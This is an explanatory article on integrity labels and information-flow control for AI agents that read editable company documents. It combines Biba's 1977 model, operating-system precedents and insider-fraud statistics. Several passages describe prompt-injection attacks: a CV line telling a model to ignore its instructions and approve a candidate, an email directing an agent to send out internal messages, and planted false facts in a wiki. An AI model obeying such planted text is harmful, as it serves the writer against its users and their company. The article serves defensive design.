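# Integrity policies for AI agents that read documents any employee can write

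## Agents that read company documents, and what integrity means for them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read data and take actions as well as answer questions. Companies connect agents to their wikis, support tickets, shared files and code, and let them act on what they find, such as by closing a ticket, changing a record or paying a bill. An integrity policy for an agent is a rule about whose writing may influence which actions. Computer security has had such rules since the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba described a model in which low-integrity data may not reach high-integrity decisions. Such a rule is fairly easy to apply to a stranger's email. It is harder to apply inside a company, because nearly every employee can write something the agent will read, and the agent needs much of that writing to be useful.

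### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an agent whether a travel claim from May has gone through, and tells it to follow up if it hasn't. The agent's software starts a list of messages with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the employee's request. It sends this list to the model along with a description of each tool the model may use. The model returns either an answer in words or a *tool call*, which is a request for the software to carry out an operation. Here it would probably request a search of the claims database. The software runs the search, adds the claim record to the list and sends the whole list back to the model, which then picks the next step, such as opening the wiki page on expenses or sending finance a reminder. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

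*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out this design formally. Two features of the design matter for security. First, the model can only request an action, and ordinary software decides whether to execute it, so a company can install a check between the request and the action. Second, on every pass the software joins the entire conversation into a single string of text. This string is the model's *context*, all the text available to it when it chooses what to do.

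### One stream of text

The string combines text with very different levels of authority, including the developer's rules, the employee's request, and whatever some colleague typed into a wiki page three years ago. In a *prompt injection*, someone exploits this mixture by putting text into material the agent will read, so that the agent follows the writer's instructions instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well do so.

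Programmers have dealt with this confusion between data and commands before. Careless websites used to paste visitors' text straight into queries written in SQL, the language of databases, and attackers typed commands into the form. Programmers solved this by fixing the shape of the query first and sending the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never run that text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places buffer overflows and cross-site scripting (an attacker's code running in somebody else's web page) in the same family, and notes that engineers beat these too by changing the structure, after attempts to recognise malicious input had failed. Prompt injection has no such fix so far. English has no grammar that separates commands from content, and, as David C explains,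 the model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from its context. Developers may therefore never fully fix the problem, and should design for a model that is "inherently confusable".

But developers do wrap each message in tags that identify it as the system's, the user's or a tool's, and they train models to rank the tags, so that the model treats tool output as information and never as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well this works. They took neutral passages of web text, wrapped each one in five different role tags, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran it on a conversation with deliberately wrong tags. In gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from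 OpenAI, the classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning, even though they were tagged as a user's words. The measured confusion also predicted behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier found the least confusion to 70 percent where it found the most.

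How often an attack works on a recent model depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an attacker using a fixed set of known attacks succeeded within 15 tries 1.0 percent of the time. An attack program trained on the test scenarios themselves, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, broke 31 of them, and 18 when Anthropic turned on filters that inspect tool results. Without the filters, the same program broke only 7 of the 40 against Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. For long office tasks, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark made by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports success rates of 2.4 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent against GPT-6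 Astra and 10.0 percent against Claude Fable 5.2.

The lower figures probably understate the risk when the attacker is an employee. Anthropic points out that real attackers typically don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. An employee may use the same agent every day and can watch how it responds. A bigger problem is that these tests count only planted instructions. An employee could plant a false fact instead, such as by editing a wiki page to give a supplier a new bank account number, and a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection could still send the money there.

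### Integrity and confidentiality, writing and reading

Security engineers distinguish two properties of data. *Confidentiality* means only people entitled to learn the data can learn it. *Integrity* means only people entitled to influence the data, or a decision based on it, have influenced it. A leaked salary file is a failure of confidentiality, while a payroll clerk raising their own salary in that file without approval is a failure of integrity, even if the file never leaves the office.

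An attack can break both integrity and confidentiality. In an example from Anthropic, an email contains hidden instructions to send out the last month of internal messages. The agent obeys a stranger, which is the integrity failure, and then mails the messages out, which is the confidentiality failure. If the company blocked the outgoing mail, the agent would still obey strangers, and it could send a payment to the wrong account without leaking anything.

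The two properties also combine in opposite directions when an agent draws on several documents. Costa and colleagues give the arithmetic. Suppose users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only the people on both lists may read a text that draws on both documents:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Now suppose the same lists name the people who may *write* each document. Anyone on either list could have influenced the combined text:

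{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

So each additional document the agent reads can only narrow the set of people allowed to see its output and widen the set of people who may have influenced it.

Companies have long had good reason to restrict who can read sensitive documents, because once the wrong person has read a merger plan, nobody can undo it. Write permission on a wiki or a ticket queue looked less dangerous. A bad edit usually leaves a history, someone can revert it, and until recently a person read the page before any decision was made and might notice something wrong. A company can sensibly let every employee edit a page, but once an agent with a payment tool reads that page, every employee has a say in which bills the company pays, even if nobody decided they should.

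Security tools for agents show the same priority. In Microsoft's engineering article *Information-flow control*, a confidentiality label can name individual readers, but the integrity label in every example is either trusted or untrusted. In one example, an assistant has read an email from Priya with early sales figures and another from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. The software works out that only Alex, the mailbox owner, may read a reply that draws on both emails, and it stops the assistant from sending that reply to Marco on its own. A two-valued integrity label could not support the same reasoning about named writers.

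### The vocabulary of labels

An *integrity label* is a mark on a piece of data that records how much the company trusts its sources, or who could have written it. For example, an expenses policy that only the legal department can edit might carry the label "legal". A label that lists everyone who could have contributed is a *writer set*. Because such labels record who could have written the data, a page open to all staff gets the all-staff label even if only its careful owner has ever edited it. A label can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues warn that when someone tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text into a request, the software gives that text the user's own label, and every later check relies on that wrong label.

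Software can compare labels only if they have an *ordering*. A company might rank an auditor's report at level 2, a staff memo at level 1 and an anonymous web comment at level 0, and give anything made from several sources the lowest level among them. Writer sets have an ordering by inclusion. The set {A} is at least as safe as {A, B}, because anyone who trusts both people trusts A, but {A} and {B} have no order between them. (Costa and colleagues draw the picture the other way up, with untrusted data at the top, since their labels climb as data mixes. The rules come out the same.)

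*Taint tracking* automatically passes labels from inputs to everything that software computes from them. If an agent summarises the auditor's report together with the web comment, the summary gets level 0, even if it barely uses the comment. It is hard to tell which parts of a context shaped a model's output, so the basic method of Costa and colleagues gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. The trust level of an agent's context can therefore never rise as the agent reads more.

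*Endorsement* is a deliberate, authorised step that raises a label. For example, an accountant who receives new bank details by email can endorse them by ringing the supplier on a number already on file and then marking the details as confirmed.

The labels take effect when the agent attempts a *consequential action*, a tool call whose effects matter enough to need high-integrity grounds, such as paying a bill but not looking up a travel claim. A *reference monitor* is a small component outside the model that checks every action against the policy. For example, a short program in front of the bank's payment interface could refuse any transfer whose label is too low, whatever reasons the model gives. Narisetty and colleagues repeat James Anderson's three requirements for such a component, which date from the 1970s: it must run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people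 to verify.

The papers make opposite assumptions about which label a company's own documents should get. Costa and colleagues treat the results of a corporate database search as trusted when they describe their attacker, while Narisetty and colleagues count every retrieved document, file and email as untrusted. Trusting the whole company wiki lets any employee steer the agent. But if the company distrusts every document, only what the user types can justify a consequential action, which leaves little reason to let the agent read before it acts.

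### Three kinds of writer

Part of the disagreement comes from picturing different people. An *outsider*, like the job candidate with the hidden line in the CV, has no authorised access and reaches the agent only through channels the company leaves open, such as email or a public web form.

An *employee acting in bad faith* can write in the same places as colleagues, may well know which pages the agent uses, and can make a lie look like routine paperwork. For security purposes, this category also includes contractors and anyone who has taken over an employee's account. Demonstrations against Microsoft 365 Copilot and ServiceNow's agents show what an attacker can do with an ordinary employee's access, and breach data and case files give some idea of how often real insiders do harm.

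Employees also make mistakes. For example, someone might update the purchasing page from memory and write that orders under $20,000 need no second quote, when finance lowered the limit to $5,000 last spring. Such mistakes are presumably far more common than sabotage, and a filter that looks for signs of an attack will not catch them.

Integrity labels don't take motive into account. A rule that keeps the wiki from authorising payments depends only on who could have edited the page, so it works equally well against a saboteur and a colleague who misremembers something. It doesn't protect against either person if they work in finance and finance has the integrity level that the payment requires.

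### The purchasing agent

Consider a purchasing agent in a company of 5,000 people. It can answer questions, edit tickets and pay up to $50,000. The company gives outsiders level 0, employees level 1 and finance staff level 2, and each document takes the level of the least trusted person who can write it. Payment needs level 2. The agent reads four things:

| Source | Contents | Who can write it | Level |
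|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier list | Approved suppliers and their bank accounts | 3 finance staff | 2 |
| Wiki page | How purchasing works | All 5,000 employees | 1 |
| Ticket | A request to pay a supplier | One salesperson | 1 |
| Invoice | The amount due and an account number | An outside supplier | 0 |

Several things about this set-up are awkward, as they would be in a real company. The wiki page and the ticket have the same level, although any of 5,000 people could have changed the page and one known person wrote the ticket. The amount due appears only on the invoice, so the agent must use its least trusted source to pay the right sum. Any of the 3 finance staff can change the account the money goes to. The agent can also edit tickets, so whatever it adds to a ticket after reading an invoice will be there the next time it opens that ticket.

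## What breach data and case files say about insiders

Whether the purchasing agent needs protection from the company's own staff depends partly on how often employees abuse their access. Breach statistics cover thousands of incidents a year, but they mostly record leaks. There are far fewer case files on insiders whom police and courts have dealt with, but many of those insiders quietly changed records, which is closer to how an employee could attack the agent.

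### Breach statistics

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers about 31,900 security incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, of which about 22,600 were breaches. Nearly a hundred organisations supplied the data, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Insiders were involved in 12 percent of the breaches, down from 18 percent the year before. That figure covers employees, contractors and interns, and includes honest mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong customer.

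Deliberate abuse of access, which Verizon calls *privilege misuse*, accounts for 766 breaches, or 3.4 percent of the total. (Verizon rounds this to 3 percent on the cover and writes "just under 4%" inside.) The two previous editions reported 7 and 8 percent. Convenience was the motive in 60 percent of misuse cases, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33 percent, and spying and grudges in 4 percent each. If those proportions are accurate, roughly 300 breaches, or 1.4 percent of the total, involved an employee acting in bad faith. Errors caused more than twice as many breaches as all types of misuse combined.

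The fall from 8 percent to 3 percent is weak evidence that employees have become more honest. Verizon attributes part of the fall to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect insiders. It also collected much more bulk data on ransomware and extortion campaigns this time, and adding thousands of outside attacks lowers the insiders' share even if the number of insiders stays the same. The share also varies by industry, with Verizon finding internal actors in 5 percent of breaches in manufacturing, 19 percent in healthcare and 22 percent in education.

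A bigger problem here is that Verizon counts an incident as a breach only when data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorised, so every breach is a failure of confidentiality. An employee who changes a supplier's bank account number discloses nothing, so the change could count as an incident but would not appear in the 12 percent or the 3 percent. Verizon does report a loss of integrity in 64 percent of incidents, but that figure includes phishing emails that manipulate a person and software that an attacker installs, so it is weak evidence of how often records are altered.

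### False hires and stolen accounts

Some insiders are impostors the company hired. According to Verizon, North Korean IT workers use stolen identities to get remote jobs, while local accomplices run "laptop farms" that make them appear to work from the right region. Some hold several jobs at once, and some employers were surprised to learn that their best new hires were among them. Verizon estimates that these workers have used about 15,000 stolen identities. Each worker uses three to five at a time, which would put the number of workers in the low thousands. This estimate is rough because companies don't have to disclose that they hired one.

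Most of the workers' known activity aimed to collect wages, and Verizon could not confirm suggestions that they also let in state hackers. For an integrity policy, though, their access matters more than their motive. They have mostly taken programming jobs, though some are now moving into human resources and marketing. People in such jobs can normally edit code, tickets and wiki pages, and a company's software would correctly label everything they wrote as the work of an employee.

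An attacker can also log in as an existing employee instead of getting hired. Excluding errors and misuse, attackers abused someone's login details at some point in 39 percent of breaches. Verizon counts these attackers as external, which makes sense in a study of who commits breaches, so the 12 percent figure leaves most of them out. But a wiki records only which account made an edit, so an agent's software would give the attacker's text the same integrity label as the employee's.

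### Fraud case files

Researchers in the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University have worked on insider cases with the US Secret Service since 2001. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents in banking and finance, carried out by 26 insiders between 1996 and 2002. Insiders changed or deleted information in 78 percent of the incidents.

One of these cases closely resembles the problem with agents. Two credit union employees had permission to update credit reports when new information came in. For money, they removed bad marks from some people's reports and added made-up good ones, which led to more than $215,000 in losses. They didn't need authority to approve loans, because a lender who relied on the reports would make the bad decision for them.

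*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) used Secret Service files on 80 more recent frauds, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders for comparison. Its definition of insider fraud includes unauthorised changes to an organisation's data for personal gain, so it covers the tampering that Verizon's breach count leaves out. In one case, a loan processor who could edit any loan record took out two legitimate loans worth $39,000, then raised the amounts several times and withdrew the difference. She had stolen about $112,000 by the time a routine audit found documents missing from her loan account.

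The programme has kept adding cases. Slides from a later update, *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021), describe a collection of over 1,600 insider incidents of all kinds, about a quarter of them fraud in financial services.

| | Randazzo and colleagues | Cummings and colleagues | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 23 incidents | 80 frauds, 67 of them by insiders | Over 1,600 incidents |
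| Use of ordinary access | 87% needed only simple, legitimate commands | 71% used authorised access or a non-technical way round procedures | Authorised access is the usual method of fraud |
| Average time from start to detection | No average given | Almost 32 months (47 cases with dates) | 42 months in financial services |
| How the case came to light | 61% through people with no security role, mostly customers | 41% through audits, 39% through complaints, suspicious colleagues and the like, 6% through software (where known) | Most often through audits |

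Only 6 of the 80 fraud cases that Cummings and colleagues studied involved an insider in a technical job. The insiders had typically worked for the organisation for more than five years before they began to steal. Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, and those by other staff lasted 18.

The increase in the average from 32 to 42 months may only reflect a larger and different set of cases. Nearly all the insiders in the 2012 study had been convicted, and a fraud that a company catches within a week and settles privately is unlikely to end up in a Secret Service file, which would make the average too long. Frauds that nobody has found are also missing, and their absence would make it too short. Cummings and colleagues point out that software may look ineffective because the frauds it stopped early never became cases.

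Audits worked best, but insiders could get around them. Randazzo and colleagues describe a currency trader who changed data in a bank's trading systems for about five years to hide losses of more than $600 million. The trader apparently avoided doing so at the end of the month, quarter and year, when audits were most likely. The bank's auditors raised concerns, but they reported to the trader's supervisor and were told to stop asking. Randazzo and colleagues recommend dividing such duties between people, which Clark and Wilson had already built into a formal integrity model.

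### The arithmetic of many writers

None of these studies gives the chance that a particular employee will act in bad faith, because they count the culprits and not the honest colleagues who had the same access. But it's easy to work out how the risk grows with the number of writers. Suppose each of *n* writers has a probability *p* of acting in bad faith in a given year, independently of the others. All of them stay honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one doesn't is:

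1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Take *p* to be 1 in 10,000, a rate chosen purely for illustration. For the 5,000 employees who can edit the purchasing page, the result is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39 percent. For the 3 finance staff who can edit the supplier list, it is 0.03 percent. Other rates give other results, but the gap between small and large groups is always wide:

| Yearly chance per writer | 1 writer (the ticket) | 3 writers (the supplier list) | 5,000 writers (the wiki page) |
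|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

At the middle rate, the page is nearly 4,000 times as likely as the ticket to have a dishonest person among its possible writers, although both have level 1. A writer set would preserve that difference, and a numbered level hides it. (The 39 percent is not the chance of an attack on the page, since a dishonest employee might prefer to steal laptops.)

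Real employees don't all have the same *p*. Verizon reports that a small group of people tends to commit most of an organisation's policy violations. Some employees may also be open to blackmail. One of Verizon's data suppliers monitors almost 270,000 work computers and found that about 1 in 500 employees had used theirs to open seriously compromising material, such as extremist content. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have 10 such employees.

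The finance staff are probably more likely than most employees to turn malicious, because they have more to gain. Of the 61 insiders whose role Cummings and colleagues knew, 31 were managers or other senior staff, and among the rest the accountants did the most damage. Even if the 3 finance staff are ten times as risky as the average employee, the chance that one of them turns malicious is only 0.3 percent a year, so it still makes sense to keep the group small. But if one does, the label doesn't help, because that person is as fully authorised as the loan processor was.

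Insiders also probably don't act independently, which matters most if a company requires two people to approve a payment. At the middle rate, if two particular approvers decided separately, the probability that both would act in bad faith in the same year would be 1 in 100 million. But fraudsters recruit each other. In Miller's figures for fraud, 5 percent of cases involved insiders working together, and another 8 percent involved both fellow insiders and outsiders. Two approvers are still much safer than one, but far less safe than the 1 in 100 million figure implies.

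Stolen accounts change the calculation more than any of this, because the employee's honesty no longer matters and the thief can target the weakest account. In Verizon's data, the median share of accounts with a password that had already leaked was 4 percent, which would be 200 accounts in a company of 5,000. If the 3 finance staff are typical, the chance that at least one has such a password is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12 percent. To use a leaked password, the thief still has to match it to the right login and may face a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Even so, 12 percent is about 400 times the 0.03 percent in the middle row of the table, so for a small group of trusted writers, theft may well be a bigger danger than dishonesty.

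The group that can change the supplier list may also be larger than the 3 finance staff. An administrator can often edit the list or give someone else permission to edit it, so an accurate writer set would have to include the administrators too. Verizon found that in 16 percent of organisations, an intruder with an ordinary account had a chance of about 80 percent or more of taking over a key administrator's account or system.

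### What carries over to agents

The usual method in the fraud files would work on an agent with little change. The credit union employees edited records they were allowed to edit and left the bad decision to somebody else. A salesperson who puts a false payment request in a ticket does the same thing. Miller describes a manager who stole almost $50 million over nearly 20 years through about 250 fraudulent cheques, with the help of at least nine colleagues who did not know they were assisting a fraud. An agent with a payment tool could easily be used in the same way.

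It's less clear whether companies would catch such frauds sooner or later than before. Customers and colleagues noticed many of the old ones, and an agent that handles a purchase from start to finish removes some of those colleagues from the process. But its software can record every document the agent read before each payment. Randazzo and colleagues found that system logs helped identify the insider in 74 percent of cases, once somebody had noticed a problem.

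The numbers probably don't transfer to agents that read the wiki. Most of the insiders in the fraud files already worked with money or customer accounts, whereas such an agent gives engineers and receptionists some influence over payments that they never had before. Nobody knows how many of them would use it. The long frauds also consisted of many small thefts. In the cases that lasted 32 months or more, Cummings and colleagues counted an average of 58 thefts each, excluding the most extreme case. An attack on the purchasing agent could be a single edit that leads to a $50,000 payment and is reverted the same day.

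Verizon's finding about convenience may be a better guide to everyday misuse. If finance is slow to approve requests, somebody will sooner or later type "already approved by finance" into a ticket to hurry the agent along, without thinking of it as an attack. This is a guess, but it fits how people already treat data-handling rules.

The CERT collections described here date from 2021 or earlier, before companies commonly let language models pay bills, and Verizon has no incident pattern for an insider who misleads an agent. Its figures on employees and AI mostly concern data that employees send out to AI tools, such as source code pasted into outside chatbots. The demonstrations against Copilot and ServiceNow's agents show what an employee could do, but they don't measure how often it happens.

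## Biba's model: low-integrity data may not reach high-integrity decisions

Kenneth Biba's integrity model has rules against indirect tampering like that of the two credit union employees. Biba described it in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for a US Air Force project to build a provably secure version of Multics, a multi-user operating system. Security models at the time dealt mainly with leaks, but Biba gave the example of a database of transport routes that almost everyone should be able to read. Very few people should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

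### Subjects, objects and levels

Biba divides a computer system into active *subjects*, such as running programs, and *objects* that hold information, such as files. A subject can *observe* or *modify* an object, or *invoke* another subject by asking it to do some work. A subject observes information if the information can affect which state the subject ends up in. By that definition, a language model observes everything in its context, since any of the text could change what it writes next.

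Every subject *s* and object *o* has an integrity level, written il(*s*) or il(*o*). An object's level depends on how much damage someone could do by tampering with it. A subject's level depends on how far the organisation trusts its user and how much access the job needs. In the MITRE report, a level has two parts, a class such as Secret or Top Secret and a set of compartments such as logistics or budget control. Level A is at or below level B if A's class is no higher than B's and B includes all of A's compartments. Numbers are enough for most of what follows, so outsiders stay at 0, employees at 1 and finance staff at 2.

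### The strict rules

Under the *strict integrity policy*, which Biba recommends, levels never change and three rules apply:

- Reading: *s* may observe *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*), so no subject reads from below its own level.
- Writing: *s* may modify *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*), so no subject writes above its own level.
- Invoking: *s*₁ may invoke *s*₂ only if il(*s*₂) ≤ il(*s*₁), so no subject gives orders to a more trusted one.

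The write rule stops a low-integrity program from directly altering a high-integrity file. Without the read rule, a high-integrity program could still corrupt that file by running a tampered low-integrity file or copying a false account number from one. The invocation rule stops a low-integrity program from getting a high-integrity one to make the change for it.

Together, the read and write rules block indirect routes of any length. Suppose information travels from object *o*₁ to object *o*ₙ₊₁ through a chain of subjects, where each subject *s*ᵢ reads *o*ᵢ and then writes *o*ᵢ₊₁. At every step, the write rule gives the left half of this line and the read rule gives the right half:

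il(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(*s*ᵢ) ≤ il(*o*ᵢ)

Joining the steps gives il(*o*ₙ₊₁) ≤ il(*o*₁), so information cannot end up at a higher integrity level than it started from, however many programs handle it. The proof does not depend on what the programs do with the information, so it holds for a language model as well as for a payroll program.

The model assumes that the levels are right. Biba thought the clearance system for secrets could help set people's integrity levels too, since someone trusted not to leak information is unlikely to tamper with it. But many frauds are committed by people who had earned that sort of trust. Biba also concedes that the policy does little about accidents, because a program with enough privilege will sometimes make a change it shouldn't. If a finance clerk mistypes an account number in the supplier list, the wrong number has level 2, like everything else in the list.

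### Looser versions

The MITRE report also describes several looser policies. Under the *low-water mark* for subjects, a subject may read anything, but it drops to the level of what it reads:

il′(*s*) = min(il(*s*), il(*o*))

The write and invocation rules then apply at the new level. Low-integrity information still can't reach a high-integrity object, because any subject that carries it has already dropped to a low level. But a program can lose the right to finish its work just by opening a low-integrity file, and it has to start again to get that right back. Biba calls this "rather disagreeable behavior".

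The counterpart for objects lets any subject write to any object, and the object drops to the level of whoever wrote to it. Biba considered this version a poor choice because careless use would eventually bring everything down to the lowest level in the system. The *ring policy* keeps the write and invocation rules but removes the read rule. Levels stay fixed, and programs must check for themselves whether the data they read can be trusted.

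| Policy | When a high subject reads low data | What the policy gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | The system refuses | Access to much useful information |
| Low-water mark for subjects | The subject drops to the low level | Any certainty that a task can finish |
| Low-water mark for objects | The subject drops, and so does whatever it writes to next | Prevention, since bad changes only become visible |
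| Ring | Nothing happens | Protection against indirect tampering |

Biba also describes an audit version of the policy, which records how far each object could have been corrupted but doesn't block anything. It might suit a company that mainly wants to investigate incidents afterwards.

### The purchasing agent under each rule

A payment changes something at level 2, so the agent needs level 2 to make one. The strict policy requires the company to choose the agent's level in advance:

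| Agent's fixed level | Can read | Can edit the ticket | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Supplier list | Yes, but without reading it | Yes |
| 1 | Supplier list, wiki page, ticket | Yes | No |
| 0 | All four sources | No | No |

At level 2 the agent can pay people but can't read the ticket containing the payment request. No level allows both, because paying requires a level of at least 2 and reading the ticket requires a level of at most 1.

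Splitting the job between two agents doesn't help. Suppose a reading agent summarises the invoice and a paying agent acts on the summary. The rules would require

2 ≤ il(payer) ≤ il(summary) ≤ il(reader) ≤ il(invoice) = 0

which is impossible. The invocation rule causes trouble even earlier. A salesperson at level 1 may not invoke an agent at level 2, so most of the company couldn't ask the agent how to order a chair.

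The low-water mark lets the agent get further before it fails:

1. The agent starts at level 2 and opens the supplier list, which leaves it at 2.
2. It opens the ticket and drops to 1. From here on, the reference monitor will refuse any payment.
3. It opens the invoice to find the amount due and drops to 0.
4. It requests the payment, and the reference monitor refuses.
5. It tries to add a note to the ticket asking finance to take over. The reference monitor refuses that too, because the ticket has level 1.

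If the company used the low-water mark for objects as well, the note would go through and the ticket would drop to 0. Any agent that opened the ticket the next day would also drop to 0.

Under the ring policy, the agent reads all four sources, stays at level 2 and pays. The company then depends on the model to notice that a ticket is false, which is difficult because a well-made false ticket looks just like a real one.

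### Two levels or many

A company could avoid many of these refusals by having only two integrity levels, inside and outside. The supplier list, the wiki page, the ticket and the authority to pay would all count as inside, so only reading the invoice would lower the agent's level.

But suppose a salesperson files a ticket saying that the company owes $40,000 to an approved supplier, who is a friend, for work that never took place. The agent reads the ticket and the supplier list, stays at the inside level and pays, all without breaking a rule. The two-level policy still keeps outsiders out, but it gives all 5,000 employees the same integrity level as the 3 finance staff. Biba foresaw a similar problem, in which users share everything and by convention put it all at the top level, so the read rule no longer blocks any reads.

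Going back to three levels blocks the false ticket, but it also blocks every honest one. Adding compartments makes refusals even more frequent. If an agent at level 2 with the finance compartment opens a contract at level 2 with the legal compartment, it drops to the highest level below both, which is level 2 with no compartments. The agent can then no longer pay, even though it has read only the work of highly trusted people.

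### What happened in operating systems

Developers of operating systems faced the same choice between protection and refusals. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes an add-on for Linux that used the low-water mark with two integrity levels. System programs and their settings were high, while the network and ordinary users' files were low. A program that read anything low dropped to the low level permanently and could no longer modify system files, even if it ran with full administrator rights. LOMAC couldn't tell a hijacked program from a healthy one that had read something low, so it demoted both.

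Early prototypes showed the problems that arise when a program loses its rights in mid-task. Fraser (2000), in the mailing-list message *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*, describes a common pair of commands in which one program lists everything running on the computer and passes the list to another for display. The listing program read some low-integrity data and dropped to low integrity. It could then no longer write to the channel between the two programs, which was still high-integrity, so the user saw an empty screen and no explanation. Fraser fixed this by treating all the programs in one job as a single subject and demoting them together. This worked for commands that a person typed but caused problems for some scheduled jobs.

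The Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University calls this problem *self-revocation*. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes the lab's Linux module, which blocks a program from opening a low-integrity file if doing so would later make the program's writes fail. Programs usually cope better with a file that won't open than with a write that fails halfway through. The purchasing agent would benefit from the same approach, because the software could stop the agent before it read the ticket, when it still had the right to add a note and pass the job to finance.

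LOMAC interfered little with people's work. Fraser once reinstalled it on a colleague's computer and forgot to mention it, and the colleague, an expert who was using the machine only lightly, didn't notice for 11 days. This was partly because LOMAC separated high from low integrity roughly where Linux already separated the administrator from everyone else. Earlier versions allowed a middle level for most users' files and the internal network. People then had to open one text editor for middle-level files and another for low-level ones, and Fraser left the feature out of the later prototype. The simpler version gave ordinary users' files no protection from low-level programs.

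FreeBSD, an operating system related to Linux, offers Biba's strict rules and the low-water mark as separate optional modules. Its manual page *mac lomac.4* describes an extra label that lets a program start at a lower level and rise again later, which relaxes the rule that a program's level can only fall.

Windows has had integrity levels since Vista, and they most closely resemble the ring policy. By default, a program can't write to anything above its level, but it can read lower-level data without losing its own level. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains why the designers rejected the low-water mark. A program may already have high-level files open when its level drops. Closing them all would disrupt the program, and leaving them open would let other low-level programs take control of it and use it to reach those files. The designers instead assumed that any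 program handling untrusted data would run at a low level or check the data first, but Windows doesn't enforce this.

The Windows levels also do little to separate one employee from another. According to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*, standard users' programs get the medium level and administrators' programs get the high one. An agent running under a salesperson's account would therefore have the same level as one under an accountant's. This suits the mechanism's purpose of containing risky software, such as a web browser, that runs under the user's own account.

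### Why low labels spread and endorsement became unavoidable

Under a low-water mark, an agent can lose the right to pay each time it opens another document. If a share *q* of the documents have a high enough level for payment, and the agent opens *k* of them at random, the chance that it can still pay at the end is *q*^*k*. With 90 percent of documents qualifying, a generous estimate for a company wiki, the chance is 59 percent after 5 documents and 12 percent after 20. Real tasks are less random. For the purchasing agent the chance is zero, because every job starts with a ticket, whose level is too low for payment.

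Restarting the agent is of limited help. It can begin a new task at level 2 with an empty context, which is much easier than restarting a server. But it then has no information about the ticket, and any notes it saved before the restart keep the low level at which it wrote them.

So a system that follows the rules without exception can never use anything that starts out low, however carefully someone has checked it. Operating systems can't work like that, because software updates come from the internet. Fraser therefore gave LOMAC a copying program that let an administrator move a downloaded file to the high level, ideally after inspecting it. This is a form of endorsement. LOMAC also had a short list of trusted programs that never dropped to the low level, including the logging program and the one that lets administrators log in remotely. An attacker who took over one of these while it was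 at the high level could have changed anything.

Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, needed similar exceptions in their Linux system, even for small programs that only display a file on the screen. They also found that a single integrity label doesn't work for every file. A system log contains low-integrity text from programs that have communicated over the network, but the file needs high-integrity protection so that an intruder can't edit it. Their system therefore uses one label for who may write to a file and another for whether low-integrity data has entered it. A company's payment ledger needs both labels, because it records amounts from outside invoices but only finance should be able to change it.

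Exceptions and endorsements take work. Sun, Sekar and colleagues (2008) argue in *Practical proactive integrity preservation* that such policies have a poor record on desktop computers partly because deciding all the labels takes effort, and partly because strict rules break existing programs.

If a finance clerk endorses the whole invoice, any instructions hidden in it also rise to level 2. It's safer for the clerk to confirm only the supplier's name and the amount, and for the purchasing agent to restart with a new context containing only those two values and the supplier list. The agent then stays at level 2 and can pay. The clerk still has to check whether the company owes the money, and Biba's rules don't cover how to do that. Clark and Wilson later built their model around certified procedures for such checks.

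### Agent defences as Biba's rules

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops agent security tools, apply Biba's model directly to agents. In their scheme, an agent's integrity drops when it reads untrusted data, and it may then not authorise high-integrity actions. Only endorsement through a trusted channel can restore its integrity. They interpret several recent defences as versions of this scheme or of related ideas from the 1970s.

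Biba's model fits well with systems that label everything in the agent's context and check the label before each action, as Costa and colleagues' system does. These systems follow the model's low-water-mark policy for subjects. Narisetty and colleagues describe this policy under the traditional name of the strict read rule, which blurs a practical difference. An agent under the strict rule never opens a low-integrity ticket, while an agent under the low-water-mark policy can open it but then can't make a payment.

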